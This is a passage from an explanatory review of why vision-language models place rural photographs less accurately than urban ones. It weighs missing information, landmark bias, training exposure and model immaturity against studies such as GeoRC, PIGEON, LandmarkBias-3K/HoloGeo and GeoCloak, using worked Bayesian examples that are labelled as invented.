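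A separate explanation is that models can miss details that are visible in a photograph. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with those of expert GeoGuessr players. The best models rivalled the experts at locating scenes but were worse at identifying the evidence, and sometimes cited writing or infrastructure that wasn't there. Talreja and colleagues think this shows that models have trouble extracting fine detail from high-resolution images. This would matter more on a rural road, where the shape of a distant utility pole may be the best clue, than in a city, where a model that misses one small sign can often read another.

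Anthropic was explaining a jump between models, though, and a general improvement doesn't have to narrow the gap. If a new model gained ten points on both urban and rural scenes, the gap would stay the same.

### What an ideal guesser would do

A useful comparison for a model is an ideal guesser who knows how common every kind of scene is in every place and weighs all the evidence in a picture correctly. This guesser still makes mistakes, but only when the picture doesn't contain enough evidence to determine the place.

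Bayes' rule describes how to do the weighing. To decide between two places, the guesser starts with the odds before considering a clue and multiplies them by how many times likelier the clue is in one place than in the other:

odds of A against B after the clue = odds before the clue × (chance of the clue in A ÷ chance of the clue in B)

Suppose that 98% of photographs of Eiffel-like towers come from Paris and 2% from Las Vegas. All the numbers in this part are invented. From the tower alone, the odds are 49 to 1 for Paris. If a casino sign is also in view, and such a sign is 200 times more likely in the Las Vegas photographs, the odds for Las Vegas become 1/49 × 200, or about 4 to 1, a probability of about 80%. A guesser who ignores the sign would still give Paris a probability of 98%.

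Counting pictures gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 photographs of such towers, 98,000 show Paris and 2,000 show Las Vegas. If the sign appears in one Paris picture in a thousand and one Las Vegas picture in five, it appears in 98 pictures of Paris and 400 of Las Vegas. Someone who answers "Paris" for all 498 will be right about 20% of the time.

Over the full 100,000, however, always answering "Paris" gives 98.0% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the ideal guesser. As with other shortcuts, the fault would barely change the score on an ordinary test, but it would become clear if the tower were hidden.

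Over-reliance can also be partial. A guesser who notices the casino sign but treats it as only 10 times more likely to appear in Las Vegas than in Paris will still favour Paris by about 5 to 1. So a model might mention the sign in its explanation and get the city wrong anyway.

Missing information is different because better reasoning can't make up for it. Suppose that after using every clue in a picture of a field, an ideal guesser is left with four countries, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Its best answer is the first country, which will be wrong 70% of the time. The guesser can still report a confidence of 30%, so a model that claimed 90% on the same picture would be making a mistake that missing information doesn't explain.

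Many rural scenes may lie between these two cases, with several weak clues but no decisive one. Suppose a road is equally likely to be in any of four countries before the clues are considered, and the picture shows four independent clues, such as a pole, a crop, the soil and the road edge. If each clue is twice as likely in the right country as in any of the others, together they favour the right country over each rival by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1. That gives the right country a probability of 16/19, about 84%. A guesser who uses only one clue gives it 2/5, or 40%, so the picture looks uninformative to them even though it contains enough for a fairly confident answer.

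### Why several can be true at once

The first three explanations can fit together. The invented results below show how, using an intermediate guesser who weighs evidence perfectly but knows only what the model has learned.

| Guesser | Urban accuracy | Rural accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal guesser with full knowledge | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Ideal weighing with the model's knowledge | 90% | 74% | 16 points |
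| The model itself | 85% | 68% | 17 points |

In this example, 10 points of the gap come from missing information, because even the ideal guesser does worse in the countryside. Patchy knowledge, the exposure explanation, adds 6 points. Poor weighing adds only 1 point, because it lowers the model's score almost as much in cities (5 points) as in the countryside (6 points). Landmark bias could therefore be a serious fault in these models and still explain very little of the gap.

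If the immaturity explanation is right, the model's results should move towards those of the ideal guesser as its vision, knowledge and reasoning improve. Any gap due to missing information would remain. This explanation overlaps with exposure, because models get much of their knowledge from their training data.

Nobody can run the ideal guesser, so expert GeoGuessr players are the nearest substitute. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how the world champion Radu Casapu placed a picture of a road in Galicia, in north-western Spain. He generally uses roads and electricity poles to find the country, then vegetation, landscape and architecture to narrow it down. If experts reliably place scenes like this one, the pictures must contain enough information. An expert's failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because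 the expert may not know the region either.

The table shows what each explanation would predict if it accounted for the whole gap. Using a stronger model is the hardest of the four tests to interpret, because a new model often combines more training data, sharper vision and better reasoning.

| Explanation | Landmark masked | Experts see the same image | Model trained on rural images | Stronger model used |
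|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Accuracy rises where the landmark misled | Experts do better by combining weak clues | Little gain unless the model learns to combine clues | Gap remains if the habit does |
| Missing information | Accuracy falls, for any guesser | Experts also miss badly | Little gain | Gap remains |
| Exposure | Accuracy falls most where the surroundings are rarely photographed | Experts do better in regions they have studied | Large gain, mainly in the regions added | Gap narrows if the new data covers rural places |
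| Immaturity | Accuracy falls less for stronger models | Experts beat weak models but lose their lead to strong ones | Some gain, but not essential | Gap narrows without special rural training |

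## Is there enough in a rural photograph to place it?

According to Georgia Tech, Radu Casapu used a house, some trees and the signposts to place the road in Galicia. The distant house had white walls and a red hip roof (one that slopes down on every side), which suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed the choice to northern Portugal or Galicia, just across the border. The signposts were flat and wide, a type common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu chose Galicia.

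None of these clues identifies Galicia on its own. The roof is consistent with two countries, the trees with a region on each side of the border, and the signposts with anywhere in Spain. The signposts, which rule out Portugal, were probably the easiest clue to overlook. Someone who noticed only the house and the trees would have had to choose between Spain and Portugal, and a wrong guess of Portugal would have seemed unavoidable.

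When an expert places a rural photograph correctly, the scene must contain at least the information the expert used. It may contain more, because another guesser may know a clue that the expert doesn't. One success could be luck, and a news article will tend to feature a successful guess, so the evidence has to come from many scenes.

### What expert players achieve

Talreja and colleagues had three expert GeoGuessr players, all co-authors of the paper, locate 500 Street View scenes between them. One of the players, Casapu, named the right country 97.3% of the time, and the other two scored 96.7% and 90.0%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2%. The experts' percentages match scores out of the 150 scenes that all three worked on, while the models' match scores out of the full 500, so the two sets of scenes weren't quite the same.

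The scenes came from popular GeoGuessr maps, whose makers pick random coordinates and take the nearest Street View image. This method should produce many rural scenes, but at least one map covers only urban places, and Talreja and colleagues don't report rural scenes separately. The experts' written reasons suggest that they needed few clues found only in cities. A language model sorted those reasons by type, counting 941 mentions of infrastructure, such as poles and bollards, and 797 of vegetation, compared with 218 of language and 84 of culture.

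In one case, an expert concluded that a raised asphalt road through rice and corn fields was in Bangladesh. A motorcycle's short white number plate suggested Bangladesh or Thailand, and Thailand more often uses concrete for such roads. The corn and fruit trees pointed to the west of Bangladesh, most likely Rajshahi division. The fields were green and flooded, so Google must have photographed them during the summer monsoon, and the expert knew that Rajshahi has Street View images from that season.

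The experts mentioned the Street View car, the camera quality or the map's coverage 308 times, but these clues wouldn't help with an ordinary photograph. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have. Their scores therefore slightly overstate how well people can place a photograph from the scenery alone.

Competitive matches cover a wider range of skill. Haas and colleagues entered PIGEON in 458 of them and recorded its opponents' errors. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, the median error was 151 km for players in the Champion division (the top 0.01%), 174 km in the Master division and 1,714 km in the Gold division. The Gold players' median error was 11 times the Champions' on the same kind of imagery, so most of the difference must come from what the players knew and noticed. Beginners' errors are therefore a poor measure of how much information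 a picture holds. Jay and colleagues, for example, took their human baseline from eight volunteers, including themselves, who had little or no GeoGuessr experience.

Human players seem to benefit from urban clues too. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) reports that players tend to do well in Germany, France and Japan, and that distinctive languages on urban street signs help them identify a country quickly.

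The match results are a poor comparison for a model that sees one photograph, because players could pan and move. They had at least 15 seconds to do this after an opponent guessed, and moving a short way along a country road may reveal a signpost or a village. Their success therefore reflects the information in the place and its surroundings, which can be much more than one picture contains. On the other hand, rounds get harder as a match goes on, which probably increased the players' errors.

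PIGEON's results show how much it can help to turn the camera. With one view of each location, a version of the system named the right country 74.7% of the time and missed by more than 2,500 km in 7.2% of cases. With four views, it named the right country 87.6% of the time and missed by that much in 2.0% of cases. The 13-point difference in country accuracy is about as large as the urban–rural gap for some of the small open models. Many of the worst misses happened because the single view left out information that the other views of the same spot supplied.

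Experts also play from a single frame. PC Gamer's *'This time I'm actually cooked'* describes three kinds of match at the GeoGuessr World Cup, one of which forbids moving, panning and zooming. Players' errors in rural rounds of that kind would be a much better comparison for vision-language models than the division medians.

### When every guesser misses

Some researchers conclude that a photograph contains too little information to place it just because their methods fail to do so. *GeoRouter* (2026) describes a system that chooses, for each photograph, between searching a database and asking a vision-language model. It attributes the largest errors to the "fundamental ambiguity" of pictures such as open fields and featureless seascapes, which neither method could place reliably. The failure of both methods is stronger evidence than the failure of one, but both may lack the same knowledge.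 Guessing Portugal for Casapu's road would have seemed just as excusable to anyone who didn't know about the signposts.

A guess can miss by hundreds of kilometers and still be partly successful. In *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), a system called ETHAN missed a generic Australian beach by 250 km, and human players missed it by about 300 km on average. The paper describes the scene as lacking clear geographic markers. But Australia is about 4,000 km across, so guessers who came that close had either found useful information in the picture or been lucky. ETHAN's worst guess put a Nevada desert in Mongolia. The paper gives that error as over 5,200 km, though the two places are more than 8,000 km apart.

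Some of the least informative pictures are not rural. Haas and colleagues found that PIGEON's probabilities were most spread out on Street View scenes of forests, open water, tunnels, interiors and football stadiums. When Dufour and colleagues gave their system a picture taken inside an American football stadium, it could identify the country but not the city, and it concentrated the probability around several large American cities with well-known teams.

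### Mistakes with a lookalike

Bharadwaj and colleagues used their search for lookalikes to calculate a "Geographic Error Reasonableness" score, the share of a model's mistakes that count as reasonable. A mistake counts as reasonable if at least one of the five pictures most similar to the photograph comes from the country the model guessed. A stricter version requires two. They found the similar pictures with CLIP, repeated the procedure with SigLIP and averaged the two results.

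On GeoGuessr-50k, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that 44.4% of Qwen3-VL-4B's mistakes were reasonable, the highest share of the nine models, and 25.9% passed the stricter test. LLaVA-Vicuna-7B had the lowest share of reasonable mistakes, at 10.7%, and 5.7% of its mistakes passed the stricter test.

They also counted the borders between the guessed country and the true one, treating each island nation as bordering its nearest neighbour. Guessing Portugal for a German scene, for example, is three borders off, through Spain and France. Of Qwen3-VL-4B's wrong guesses, 42.4% were in an adjacent country and 47.8% were three or more borders away. For LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, 90.5% were three or more borders away.

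The number of borders between two countries is a rough substitute for the distance between them. Norway and North Korea are only two borders apart, because both touch Russia. Border counts don't measure visual similarity either. Bharadwaj and colleagues give Portugal and Brazil as an example of distant countries that can look alike.

Both measures are shares of a model's mistakes, so they don't show how many mistakes it makes. Multiplying each share by the model's error rate gives the number of pictures in every 100 on which it makes that kind of mistake.

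| Model, on GeoGuessr-50k | Wrong country | Wrong, with a lookalike from the guessed country | Wrong, with no such lookalike | Wrong by three or more borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 25 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33 | 10 | 23 | 22 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 35 | 12 | 23 | 18 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 64 | 7 | 57 | 58 |

Across all nine models, mistakes with a lookalike stay between 7 and 12 per 100 pictures, while total mistakes range from 25 to 64. The better models do better almost entirely because they make fewer mistakes without a lookalike. The missing-information explanation predicts roughly this pattern, in which every model fails on a core of ambiguous pictures. But more than half of Qwen3-VL-4B's mistakes have no lookalike, so the explanation doesn't account for them.

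The score has several weaknesses as a measure of missing information. About a fifth of GeoGuessr-50k comes from the United States, so five random pictures would include at least one American scene 67% of the time. Lookalikes aren't random, but a model that answers "United States" when unsure will still get some credit by chance. A mistake also counts as reasonable when four of the five lookalikes come from the true country and only one from the guessed country, even though the comparison favours the right answer.

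The choice of photo collection matters even more. Qwen3-VL-4B's score falls from 44.4% on GeoGuessr-50k to 17.1% on OpenStreetView-5M and 8.3% on CityGuessr68k. The model's mistakes are unlikely to be that much less reasonable in cities. CityGuessr68k has about 400 clips per city, so a frame's closest lookalikes probably come from the same city rather than the guessed country. OpenStreetView-5M covers so many countries that it may contain few pictures of the guessed one.

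The score also depends on how the encoder measures similarity. CLIP and SigLIP gave scores within about 3 points of each other, but both compare whole pictures and could easily rate two roads as similar when an expert would tell them apart by their signposts. A high score therefore means that a mistake was understandable, which is a weaker claim than that the picture held too little information. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't calculate the score separately for urban and rural scenes, so it can't show whether rural mistakes are easier to excuse.

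### Forests in the north and in the tropics

The results by climate zone come closer to testing whether ambiguity makes a scene hard to place. In their supplementary results, Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often a model's five guesses included the right country. The table shows Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy with one guess and with five.

| Zone | GeoGuessr-50k: pictures | One guess / five | OpenStreetView-5M: pictures | One guess / five |
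|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boreal | 1,607 | 52.1% / 93.2% | 569 | 69.8% / 98.4% |
| Temperate | 8,446 | 74.6% / 87.1% | 5,910 | 54.6% / 72.0% |
| Mediterranean | 1,514 | 73.8% / 89.8% | 96 | 53.1% / 78.1% |
| Arid | 1,646 | 60.5% / 80.1% | 8,304 | 39.1% / 61.6% |
| Tropical | 78 | 43.6% / 70.5% | 2,337 | 19.0% / 33.8% |

Boreal scenes are among the hardest in one collection and the easiest in the other, but in both, the model's five guesses nearly always include the right country. It recognizes the northern forest and then has trouble choosing between the few countries that have it. For tropical scenes in OpenStreetView-5M, all five guesses are wrong two times out of three. Shown a dense forest in Bangladesh, Qwen3-VL-4B guessed India, Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam.

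Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these differences to the number of countries that share a look. This explains the low tropical scores well, but it is less helpful for boreal forest, which belongs to the same few countries in both collections. How evenly the pictures are divided among those countries probably matters too. If five countries share a look and supply equal numbers of pictures, an ideal guesser with no other clue will be right 20% of the time. If one country supplies 70% of the pictures, the guesser can score 70% by always naming it, even though each picture contains no more information than before.

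Among the weaker models, LLaVA-Mistral-7B scored 4.7% with one guess and 88.2% with five on the boreal scenes of OpenStreetView-5M. The tiny InternVL2.5-1B scored 60.5% with one guess on the same scenes, but only 11.0% on the boreal scenes of GeoGuessr-50k. This is probably because one country supplies most of the boreal pictures in OpenStreetView-5M, and InternVL2.5-1B tends to name that country first while LLaVA-Mistral-7B names another. A rural score can therefore rise or fall with the mix of countries in the test, even if the model and the kind of scenery stay the same.

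Models may score low on tropical photographs because they have seen fewer captioned pictures of tropical countries, rather than because the photographs lack information. The expert who placed the road in Bangladesh found plenty of clues in the photograph.

### How much of the gap this can explain

The experts' scores give a rough upper estimate of how much missing information contributes to the urban-rural gap in country accuracy. Casapu scored 97.3%, naming the wrong country for four of 150 scenes. If half the scenes were rural and all four mistakes were among them, he scored about 95% on rural scenes and 100% on urban ones, a gap of 5 points. Qwen3-VL-4B's gap on GeoGuessr-50k was 15 points. On those assumptions, missing information would explain at most a third of the model's gap.

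That estimate depends on the share of rural scenes, which Talreja and colleagues don't give. If only 30 of the 150 were rural, the same four mistakes could mean a gap of up to 13 points. The two sets of scenes also differ, and Casapu may have gotten some answers right by using clues specific to Street View. Still, Casapu missed so few countries that most rural scenes can probably be placed. The larger gain that fine-tuning gave a small model on rural scenes also supports this conclusion.

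Allowing Qwen3-VL-4B five guesses instead of one narrows its urban-rural gap on GeoGuessr-50k from about 15 points to 8, with 93.4% of urban scenes right and 85.0% of rural ones. The 7-point narrowing doesn't necessarily reflect ambiguity between a few similar countries, because gaps tend to shrink as scores approach 100%. The model failed on rural scenes 1.9 times as often as on urban ones with one guess, and 2.3 times as often with five. Confusion among a handful of countries can't be the whole problem, because in 15% of rural scenes the right country wasn't among the five guesses.

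Missing information probably matters more for the exact location. Haas and colleagues divided PIGEON's 5,000 test locations into fifths by population density and found that the median error fell as density rose, to less than 10 km in the densest fifth. PIGEON had trained on many rural images, so a lack of them is less likely to explain the difference than it would be for a model trained on web photographs. Part of the difference arises because cities are smaller than farming regions. A model that recognizes a city is already within a few kilometres of the right spot, while one that recognizes a farming region may still be 100 km away. To get closer, it needs a clue that varies within the region, and a picture of a field may not contain one.

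## Does a landmark crowd out the other evidence?

Zhou and colleagues blame landmark bias when models mistake the Las Vegas replica of the Eiffel Tower for the original. But a model could also make that mistake because the scene contains little other evidence, or because it hasn't learned to associate that evidence with Las Vegas.

Other copies of the tower show how hard it is to tell whether a landmark crowds out the other evidence or the picture has little other evidence in it. *G3* (2024) describes an earlier geolocation system that correctly located the original tower and a copy in the United States, but not a copy in China. The paper suggests that the American copy had more reference objects around it. If so, the tower didn't stop the system from using the surroundings when they were informative enough, and the picture of the Chinese copy may have contained fewer clues.

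Anthropic's example of the Stags Head pub in Cape Town is just as ambiguous. Sonnet 5's choice of Wellington fits the idea that the famous New Zealand pub overrode the other evidence, but Opus 5's choice of Melbourne doesn't. Opus seems to have picked up evidence against the famous pub but lacked the information to identify the right one. Both answers were more than 10,000 km from Cape Town.

### Three versions of one photograph

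Zhou and colleagues measure a landmark's influence by giving a model three versions of each photograph: the full picture, the picture with the landmark masked, and a crop showing only the landmark. They use an object detector called GroundingDINO to find the landmark. For each version, they estimate the probability the model assigns to different locations.

The crop shows which place the landmark suggests on its own. Call that place L and the true place T. Bias Intensity, or BI, measures how much the landmark raises the probability of L:

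BI = log P(L | full picture) − log P(L | landmark masked)

A landmark can have a strong influence and still be helpful, so they added a measure called Bias Harmfulness, or BH:

BH = [log P(T | landmark masked) − log P(L | landmark masked)] − [log P(T | full picture) − log P(L | full picture)]

Each bracket is the log odds of the true place against the place the landmark suggests. BH is positive if hiding the landmark improves those odds.

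Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the Las Vegas photograph. The numbers are invented.

| Place | Full picture | Tower masked |
|---|---|---|
| Paris (L) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Las Vegas (T) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The tower triples the probability of Paris, so BI is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The odds of Las Vegas against Paris are 1 to 6 with the tower visible and 3 to 2 with it masked. Masking makes the odds nine times higher, so BH is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.20. Half of BH comes from the tower making Paris more probable and half from it making Las Vegas less probable.

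If the landmark suggests the right place, L and T are the same, so both brackets are zero and BH is zero, however large BI is. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is a photograph of the Merlion, Singapore's statue of a lion with a fish's tail. They give it a negative BH because the statue correctly suggests Singapore, but by their formula BH should be zero.

BH can be negative when the landmark looks misleading on its own but helps in context. In one example from Ukraine, the model answered Russia when given only the landmark or only the surroundings, but the full picture moved it towards Ukraine. The landmark did not crowd out the other evidence here, because the two were more informative together than either was alone.

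### How the test pictures were chosen

Zhou and colleagues used the two measures to build a benchmark called LandmarkBias-3K. They took pictures from Google Landmarks and MP-16, another large geolocation collection, and used the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B to estimate the probabilities. They kept pictures for which BI and BH were both above zero and removed geographically ambiguous ones by hand, which left 3,000 images.

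This rule selects pictures in which the landmark pulls one particular model towards a wrong place, even if the model's final answer is still right. Suppose that showing the landmark lowers the true place's probability from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises the wrong place's from 0.05 to 0.1. Both measures are positive, but the true place is still the model's best guess. Because the cutoff is zero, the rule also selects pictures where the effect is tiny.

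The benchmark's median BI is 2.37, which means the landmark makes the place it suggests about 10.7 times more probable. The median BH is only 0.28, which means the landmark worsens the true place's odds against that place by a factor of about 1.3. In a picture with both values, the landmark would also make the true place about 8 times more probable, perhaps because it narrows the search to the right region but points to the wrong town. The two medians may come from different pictures, but they don't suggest that the typical landmark in this collection crowds out the true place.

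BI may also be large because masking damages the picture. A blank patch in the middle of a street may lower the probability the model assigns to every specific place, which would make BI positive even if the landmark had no special influence. BH is less affected by this problem, because an equal proportional fall in the probabilities of L and T cancels out.

A simple control is to mask a random area of the same size. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, applied this to Street View images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles. They removed text, vehicles, vegetation or sky from each picture, filled in the gap, and compared the effect with removing the same number of pixels elsewhere. In one fine-tuned version of CLIP, removing vegetation changed 7.9% of the predictions and removing text changed 1.8%. Even with the control, they warn against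 using such figures to rank the clues by importance, because the masks differ in size and quality. Zhou and colleagues report no equal-area control for their landmarks.

The broad definition of a landmark makes the problem worse because it includes landforms and vegetation. A box around a mountainside, unlike one around a statue, can cover most of the picture, which may leave little other evidence for the landmark to crowd out.

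Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the measures depend on the model that produces them. They divided the pictures into low, middle and high thirds by score, once with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and once with InternVL3-78B. For BI, the models put 57% of pictures in the same third and 96% in the same or a neighbouring third. For BH, the figures were 55% and 84%. Random sorting would give 33% and 78%. The models therefore agree fairly well on which landmarks are influential but less well on which are harmful, so a picture that misleads one model may not mislead another.

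### What the scores show

On LandmarkBias-3K, Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 16.83% of the pictures within 25 km of their true location, which Zhou and colleagues count as the right city. HoloGeo, their further-trained version of that model, placed 27.27% within that distance. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released in 2024, placed 30.53% without that training. It also did slightly better than HoloGeo within 200 km (47.5% against 47.1%) and slightly worse within 750 km (67.8% against 68.2%).

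The low scores don't show that landmarks caused the errors. On YFCC4k, an ordinary set of Flickr photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did even worse, placing 11.5% within 25 km. Many of those pictures probably contain few clues of any kind, while the pictures in LandmarkBias-3K contain something the detector could pick out. The two scores therefore can't be compared directly as measures of bias.

Comparing accuracy on the same 3,000 pictures with and without their landmarks would be more informative. If the landmarks crowd out good evidence, a model should name the right city more often when they are masked. Zhou and colleagues made masked versions to calculate BI and BH, but they report accuracy only for the full pictures.

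The choice of pictures may also put Qwen2.5-VL-7B at a disadvantage. They were selected because their landmarks misled a larger model from the same family, and the smaller model may well share its weaknesses. GPT-4o was not used in the selection. HoloGeo had a different advantage, because its training pictures came from the same two collections as the benchmark.

### Rewarding a model for using several clues

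HoloGeo is still a useful experiment because its training directly targets the supposed fault. Zhou and colleagues assembled about 30,000 training pictures, some with misleading landmarks, some with harmless ones and some with none. For each picture, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or OpenAI's o3 described several boxed regions, explained how they fitted together and named a country and city. InternVL3-78B then checked the explanations.

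These explanations may not show how anyone would find the place without being told where it is. Zhou and colleagues write that the annotating models had no access to the true location, but the prompt in their appendix includes the country and city, followed by an instruction to draw a conclusion from visual evidence alone. A model given the answer can easily find several clues that seem to support it.

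They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,500 of these examples. They used the rest for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight answers to each picture and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is

reward = format + 1.2 × location + 0.3 × evidence + 0.5 × reasoning

Each part ranges from 0 to 1, so the maximum is 3. The format part rewards an answer with the required sections. The location part is 0 for the wrong country, 0.2 for the right country but the wrong city, and 1 if both are right. The evidence part is the share of the annotated regions that the model's boxes match closely. For the reasoning part, another model judges the explanation and is instructed to reject it if it relies on a single clue when others are available. The judge ignores whether the answer is correct.

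Suppose a picture has four annotated regions, one of them a tower. If an answer names the right city but boxes only the tower, and the judge gives its reasoning 0.2, it scores 1 + 1.2 + 0.075 + 0.1, or about 2.38. An answer that boxes all four regions and reasons perfectly but names the wrong city in the right country scores 1 + 0.24 + 0.3 + 0.5, or 2.04. Relying on the tower alone therefore still scores higher if it leads to the right city. If it leads to the wrong country, the one-clue answer scores only about 1.18, well below the thorough one.

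To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed each in turn and tested the result on the original Im2GPS set of 237 pictures. The full system placed 112 pictures (47.3%) within 25 km, compared with 102 (43.0%) without the evidence reward and 109 (46.0%) without the reasoning reward. The reasoning reward, which most directly penalizes reliance on one clue, therefore made a difference of three pictures. The test used ordinary pictures instead of LandmarkBias-3K, so it doesn't show which part of the training, if any, made misleading landmarks less harmful.

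HoloGeo's improvement on different test sets gives a better idea of what the training changed.

| Test set | Within 25 km: Qwen2.5-VL-7B / HoloGeo | Gain | Within 750 km: Qwen2.5-VL-7B / HoloGeo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LandmarkBias-3K | 16.8% / 27.3% | 10.4 | 44.6% / 68.2% | 23.6 |
| Im2GPS | 35.0% / 47.3% | 12.3 | 59.1% / 76.8% | 17.7 |
| Im2GPS3k | 27.9% / 38.5% | 10.6 | 49.9% / 70.8% | 20.9 |
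| YFCC4k | 11.5% / 18.9% | 7.4 | 24.1% / 51.5% | 27.4 |

The gains on ordinary pictures are about as large as the gains on pictures chosen to expose landmark bias. If the training had mainly reduced that bias, the chosen pictures should have shown the largest gains. The training seems to have made the model better at geolocation in general, perhaps partly by teaching it to give a specific country and city. Some of the gain could still come from weaker landmark bias, since ordinary sets contain landmarks too.

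Zhou and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the bias itself weakened. On LandmarkBias-3K, HoloGeo's BI and BH values cluster lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with fewer very high ones. Some of that drop could come from how they chose the pictures. They selected pictures with positive values for a Qwen model, and any change to a model that started from Qwen will tend to make its values on those pictures less extreme.

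They also produced saliency maps, which estimate how sensitive a model's output is to each part of the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and several specialist systems, the maps concentrate on statues, distinctive buildings and an aircraft, while the maps for HoloGeo cover more of the scene. This fits their explanation, but an ideal guesser would also rely mostly on a landmark if the rest of the scene held little information. A concentrated map is a sign of bias only if the other areas contained evidence that should have changed the answer.

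In one example from Zhou and colleagues, HoloGeo correctly located a medieval fortress at Khotyn in Ukraine, while two other systems chose Moldova. They credit HoloGeo's use of the settlement and landscape. But HoloGeo also identified the building as Khotyn Fortress in its explanation, so it may have succeeded by recognizing the landmark more precisely. Moldova was also a reasonable guess, since Khotyn is close to the Moldovan border.

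HoloGeo's failures show that using several clues does not guarantee a correct location. It described the fruit, wooden stalls and tarpaulins at a market in Cristo Rey, Belize, but placed the market in Accra, Ghana, nearly 10,000 km away. It mistook a rocky coast in Antigua for the Canary Islands because of the agave plants, dry ground and blue sea. No landmark misled it in either case. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to how rarely some places appear in the training data.

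The results by type of cue don't follow a single pattern either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did relatively well on pictures in the climate category but poorly at every distance on those with vegetation, landforms or cultural cues. With architecture and signs in a particular language, it often got the country right but the city wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that climate clues are less likely to tie a model to one famous place. A dominant clue seems a less likely cause of the poor results on vegetation and landforms, because the same plants and hills occur in many countries. Those results could just as well reflect missing information or limited knowledge.

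### Hiding a clue and planting a false one

Hiding the main clue in a picture shows whether a model needs that clue to locate the picture. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), a study of the privacy risks of geolocation, found that o3 could use several other clues when the main identifying ones were hidden. The model may still not use those other clues when the main ones are visible.

*GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested both hiding and planting clues, as part of developing a way to alter photographs so that models couldn't locate them. o3 listed the location clues in 172 pictures in the style of social-media posts, and a ranking rule chose one clue in each picture to edit. The table shows how well o3 then located the pictures.

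| Edit | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% |
| White patch over the chosen clue | 95.5% | 25.4% |
| Chosen clue removed by an image editor | 95.6% | 22.1% |
| False clue added | 71.4% | 13.2% |

In one example, o3 recognized a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio. Removing the front of a Tiffany & Co. shop from the image didn't change its answer, but adding a plaque with the name of the Cuban writer José Martí changed it to Coral Gables, Florida.

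Hiding a clue had little effect on country accuracy, so o3 must usually have had other evidence. But the hidden clues may not have been very important, because the ranking rule gives four times as much weight to a clue's small size as to its relevance. A sign that covers 2% of the picture and has a relevance of 0.3 scores 0.84, while a shopfront that covers 30% and has a relevance of 0.9 scores only 0.74. Hiding more of the picture can reduce accuracy much more. When Li and colleagues masked all visible text in their street photographs, city accuracy for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 22–28%, and their median errors rose by more than 100 km. Much of what a model might seem to rely on too heavily is therefore real evidence.

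The false clues come closer to testing crowding out, because most of the original scene was still there to contradict them. They led o3 to abandon the correct country in roughly a quarter of the pictures. But an ideal guesser would also give a plaque a good deal of weight, since few people plant false ones in their photographs. The result shows that a false clue can strongly affect o3's guess, but without an estimate of how much evidence the rest of each scene contained, it doesn't show that o3 gave the clue too much weight.

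If landmarks and signs crowd out other evidence, the effect also varies a lot between models. Xu and colleagues gave seven other models the version of each picture that had moved o3's guess farthest, whether the edit removed, replaced or added a clue. GPT-5's country accuracy fell from 98.8% to 83.4%, and Claude Opus 4's from 89.1% to 39.1%.

*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test in which the added landmark was irrelevant to the question. The researchers showed models a dish, a piece of clothing or a musical instrument and asked for its name and country of origin. They either pasted a small picture of a landmark from another country into one corner or had an image generator place the object in a scene with that landmark.

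With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 named the right country for 66.7% of the original pictures. Pasting in a landmark from a distant country left this almost unchanged, at 66.4%, while a landmark from a neighbouring country lowered it to 63.0% and a neighbouring country's flag lowered it to 49.8%. Across the models, pasted landmarks lowered average accuracy by up to 6.9 points and flags by up to 18.4. The written reasoning of a Gemini model suggests one reason for the difference. The reasoning usually began with the flag, but sometimes dismissed the landmark as unconnected with the object.

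Generated scenes had a larger effect. When the object appeared in a scene with a distant landmark, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.1%, a drop of 13.6 points. But only 16.2% of its wrong answers named the landmark's country, which is about 8 pictures in every 100. Even if the landmark caused all of those errors, something else must have caused much of the drop. The image generator may have changed details of the object, although reviewers gave a sample of its pictures an average of 4.49 out of 5 for realism.

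### When a familiar object overrides what is visible

Counting tests can separate recognition from evidence more cleanly, because the right answer is plainly visible in the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that studied Im2GPS) tested whether five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could count the parts of familiar things in altered pictures. The pictures showed birds with three legs, dogs with five, the Adidas logo with an extra stripe, and chessboards with missing pieces.

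The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and it was only 2% for animals' legs. About 76% of all their answers would have been right for the familiar version, so in most cases the models weren't miscounting at random.

Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the surroundings help trigger the familiar answer. A simple classifier they trained on the output of the models' image encoders judged the leg-counting pictures with 95% accuracy. The encoders' output evidently contained information about the extra leg, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. Some of the tasks were hard for people too, with volunteers scoring between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

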